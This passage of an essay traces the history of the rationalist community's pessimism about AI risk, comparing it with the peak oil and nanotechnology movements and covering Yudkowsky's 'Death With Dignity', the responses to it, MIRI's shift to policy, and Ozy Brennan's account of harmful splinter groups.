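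The one good piece of evidence for pessimism is the reason people repaired LessWrong. Salamon's appeal of November 2016 began with the survival of humanity. She argued that the world needed an extraordinary amount of good thinking to get through, which people could not do while their conversation was scattered over dozens of blogs. Nobody wrote anything similar about the dying atheist forums. Fear of extinction did not prevent LessWrong's decline, but it gave a few people a reason to spend years reversing it and donors a reason to fund them.

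### Pessimists who faded away

The comparison with New Atheism began with a pessimistic movement that survived, which may make pessimism look more useful than it is. Suppose 100 movements expect a disaster and 5 last twenty years, while 20 expect to win and 2 last that long. Five of the seven survivors are pessimistic, so someone who studies only survivors will probably conclude that pessimism helps, even though the optimistic movements were twice as likely to last.

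The peak oil movement was pessimistic too, but it didn't last. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970 and then decline. It peaked in 1970. In the 2000s a movement formed around the idea that world production would soon peak too, and that modern economies might collapse without cheap oil. Its best-known website, *The Oil Drum*, opened in 2005, the year before *Overcoming Bias*. Engineers and geologists argued over graphs there and believed that governments were ignoring a catastrophe. When oil reached $147 a barrel in July 2008, they seemed to be right.

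The peak oil movement had most of the advantages that might have helped the rationalists. It had an unsolved problem, a deadline, a constant supply of news and an enemy that was not a religious or ethnic group. Then American companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracturing the rock. US oil production more than doubled between 2008 and 2018 and passed its 1970 record. *The Oil Drum* stopped publishing in 2013, when its editors said too few people were still contributing.

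The historian Matthew Schneider-Mayerson surveyed more than 1,500 people who believed in peak oil. Many of them had prepared for the collapse privately, for instance by storing food or learning to grow it, rather than campaigning for new policies. Private preparation makes sense for people who think nobody can prevent the collapse, because having their own food could still help them live through it. It also left the movement with few organisations that could outlive the public's interest. People who fear superintelligence can't prepare in this way, since nobody expects having their own food to protect them from it.

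The fear of runaway nanotechnology faded more quietly. In 2002 Chris Phoenix, who later wrote with Drexler about the technology's dangers, co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology to prepare governments for it. Nobody built the feared machines, and the centre gradually became inactive. Drexler's own institute, Foresight, survived by taking up other subjects, including AI safety.

Both fears weakened when the danger seemed less likely or further away, however gloomy the believers had been, and the fear of AI grew when the danger seemed closer. These two cases suggest that a pessimistic movement depends heavily on outside events, though they can't establish a rule. The rationalists have not yet experienced anything like the shale boom, so nobody knows how they would react.

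### "Death With Dignity"

For most of its history the community was pessimistic about the default outcome but still hoped somebody would solve alignment. Yudkowsky gave up that hope in stages. In December 2020 MIRI told its supporters that the research it had concentrated on since 2017 had largely failed. In his April 2022 post, Yudkowsky went much further, writing that it was obvious humanity would not solve the problem "or even try very hard". By then he had moved from Anna's position to one more pessimistic than Ben's.

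Besides proposing a new way to measure progress, Yudkowsky warned readers about a common method of staying cheerful. A researcher decides that humanity is doomed unless AI progress slows down, and therefore makes plans for a world in which it does. Later he adds a second convenient assumption, and then a third. If each has a 20 percent chance of being true, whatever happens with the others, his plans suit only

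0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8 percent of the possible futures. Yudkowsky wanted people to work in the world they were probably in, even if it was a bad one. He also insisted that the situation gave nobody permission to do anything unethical or desperate.

Some members objected more to the framing than to the forecast. Within a week Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on computer security, answered with a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still save the game, and playing to them means playing as if one will turn up. Ladish thought people work harder when trying to win than when trying to lose well. His advice resembles the habit Yudkowsky had just criticised, though a good player assumes only one lucky card and knows the odds against it.

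Paul Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's forecast in a long reply that June. He agreed that AI might well take over, but thought Yudkowsky was far too confident about how hard alignment would be and how little researchers could learn from weaker systems. The following year Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. So pessimism about success was never universal in the community, even among people who had worked on the problem for a decade.

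The post seems to have drawn people into alignment work. The researcher John Wentworth, whom Lightcone quotes, would not be surprised if most of those who took up alignment in the following year did so mainly because of it. He based this on occasional conversations with newcomers, most of whom told him either that they hadn't realised how dire things looked or that "I thought the MIRI folks were on it".

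The second answer suggests why a gloomy post could draw people in. Somebody who believes capable people are handling a problem has little reason to join them. When those people announce that they have failed, the danger looks worse, but more help also looks more useful. The newcomers may have concluded that they were needed without accepting that the cause was lost.

The post drove other people away. In the comments on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, a reader from a rural area described severe anxiety about AI and complained of an "AI doomtide" since Yudkowsky's announcement. This reader had hidden the subject from the front page and was close to blocking LessWrong. Another agreed that the posts were often extremely upsetting. When someone suggested joining the field, a software engineer with three children replied that it would mean starting a new career on a lower salary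 and perhaps moving house. These readers were afraid but had nothing useful to do about it, the combination that works worst in experiments on frightening messages.

Wentworth met people who had joined, and the comments came from people who had nearly left, so neither group shows how many people joined or left in total. But the site's managers feared that people with other interests would see only posts about AI and leave, and that the site would lose the culture of careful reasoning that made its writing about AI worth reading. So in early 2023 they began to rank posts about rationality higher on the front page.

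When MIRI despaired of its first plan, solving alignment through research, it turned to one it had neglected for twenty years. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and try to get governments to agree on a halt. The campaign led to the 2025 book, whose last chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Yudkowsky remained pessimistic about researchers solving alignment in time, but a campaign for a treaty makes sense only if governments might sign one. Others were moving the same way. In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI", and Eli Tyre, a member of the community, credits it with helping to change what the community was willing to consider.

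### People who wanted something else

Pessimism was not the main complaint of the postrationalists who left the movement. Tara Isabella Burton, who interviewed several of them for The New Atlantis, thinks they lost faith in the rationalists' "chipper, distinctly liberal optimism". They no longer believed that clever people with the right methods could save the world, and they missed beauty, ritual and a sense of the sacred. One of their maxims is that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring. Some took up Buddhism, tarot or the occult.

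Some of her interviews do concern the strain of trying to prevent extinction. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had sacrificed his own wishes because he thought the work required it, and he judged possible friends by how useful they would be as allies against existential risk. He reconsidered only after a crushing depression and a stomach illness left him unable to work. Believing that everything depends on the cause can keep someone working for years and then burn them out. But Alterman's employer also worked on poverty, and people who expect to win can make the same sacrifices, so his story is as much about urgency as about pessimism.

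Peter Thiel, the institute's first rich donor, thinks the movement turned against technology. In a 2022 talk he said its members had gone from transhumanists to Luddites in fifteen years, and that "Death With Dignity" had finally confirmed it for him. He is partly right, because the institute had once hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself and by 2022 had given up that hope. But the fear was not new. When Thiel began to give money in 2006, Yudkowsky had already believed for about four years that AI would kill everyone by default.

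Thiel added another criticism in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler (2024). He compared the rationalists to Calvinists, who, as he sees it, consider people too depraved to think. Rationalists present themselves as pure reasoners, he said, but privately regard their own minds as "spaghetti code", or tangled programming, that can at best be a little less wrong. He also wanted to add a totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks, because it frightens him at least as much as the others. Bostrom's definition has covered permanent tyranny since 2002, so the disagreement is over how to balance the risk of tyranny against the risk from AI. Inspectors who could search any data centre on Earth might prevent a dangerous AI, but they would also be useful to a tyrant. Thiel doesn't explain how he would deal with the AI.

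The extropians never stopped arguing for optimism. When More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online in January 2026, More returned to his oldest theme, that everyone alive is dying of old age and superintelligent machines might prevent it. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call that a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. The others preferred several imperfect safeguards to a single perfect one, reasoning that one will usually catch what another misses. Vita-More said that they had known each other for decades and were "not aligned." Mindplex's reporter, who enjoyed the meeting, describes himself as firmly in the pro-AI camp.

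More's career counts against the theory that pessimism keeps people engaged. He founded his magazine in 1988 and has been making the case for technology ever since. Yudkowsky has been warning against it for less time, and in the 1990s he himself used More's argument against delay. More's institute closed, but his optimism clearly didn't make him lose interest.

### The splinter groups

A few small groups within or near the community have done serious harm. In 2025 the rationalist Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups and others who knew the community's early years. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology, ended with factions fighting each other through occult rituals. Former members of Black Lotus, a Burning Man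 camp, described coercion and sexual abuse.

The worst case is a loose group of vegan anarchists known as the Zizians, whom investigators have linked to six violent deaths, including those of two members. Brennan admits that any account of life inside the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview.

Many academics who study abusive groups regard the groups' beliefs as excuses, and look for the real cause in isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Brennan's interviewees mostly disagreed, and thought that isolation had made things worse but that the beliefs came first. In Brennan's view, the beliefs that mattered most were about subjects other than AI. The Zizians held an obscure version of decision theory according to which one should always escalate when threatened, Leverage had a theory of the mind, and Black Lotus had a conviction that everyone is secretly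 selfish.

Brennan treats the fear of AI as a secondary cause. If humanity is about to go extinct, it can seem pointless to be a nurse or a novelist. But most people can't get a job in AI safety, and those who can't may attach themselves to any project that promises to help. Some spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can be useful, which makes them easy to exploit. The size of the danger also makes everything they do seem enormously important. One person who knew the Zizians suggested that an argument about the dishes and a gunfight with the police could come to feel equally important.

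The same fear did no such damage elsewhere. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by telling himself that the whole future depended on it. Brennan credits the community with helping Blume turn that belief into skills and a more stable life. Brennan found that groups went wrong when they spent their days on long, tense conversations about each other's psychology, and tended to stay healthy when they had practical goals outside the group. Even at Leverage, the people developing a cryptocurrency did better than those who analysed one another for ten hours at a time.

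Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists form more abusive groups than other people. Brennan knew many of the interviewees personally, and one suspected that the community's troubles are just more interesting to read about. But Brennan's advice from the interviews addresses the fear directly. Brennan says rationalists should be honest with newcomers about how unlikely they are to get a job in AI safety, stop treating other lives as pointless, and agree that nobody should do some things, such as murder, however good the argument seems. Blume now works as a programmer and gives money to charities for AI safety and global health.
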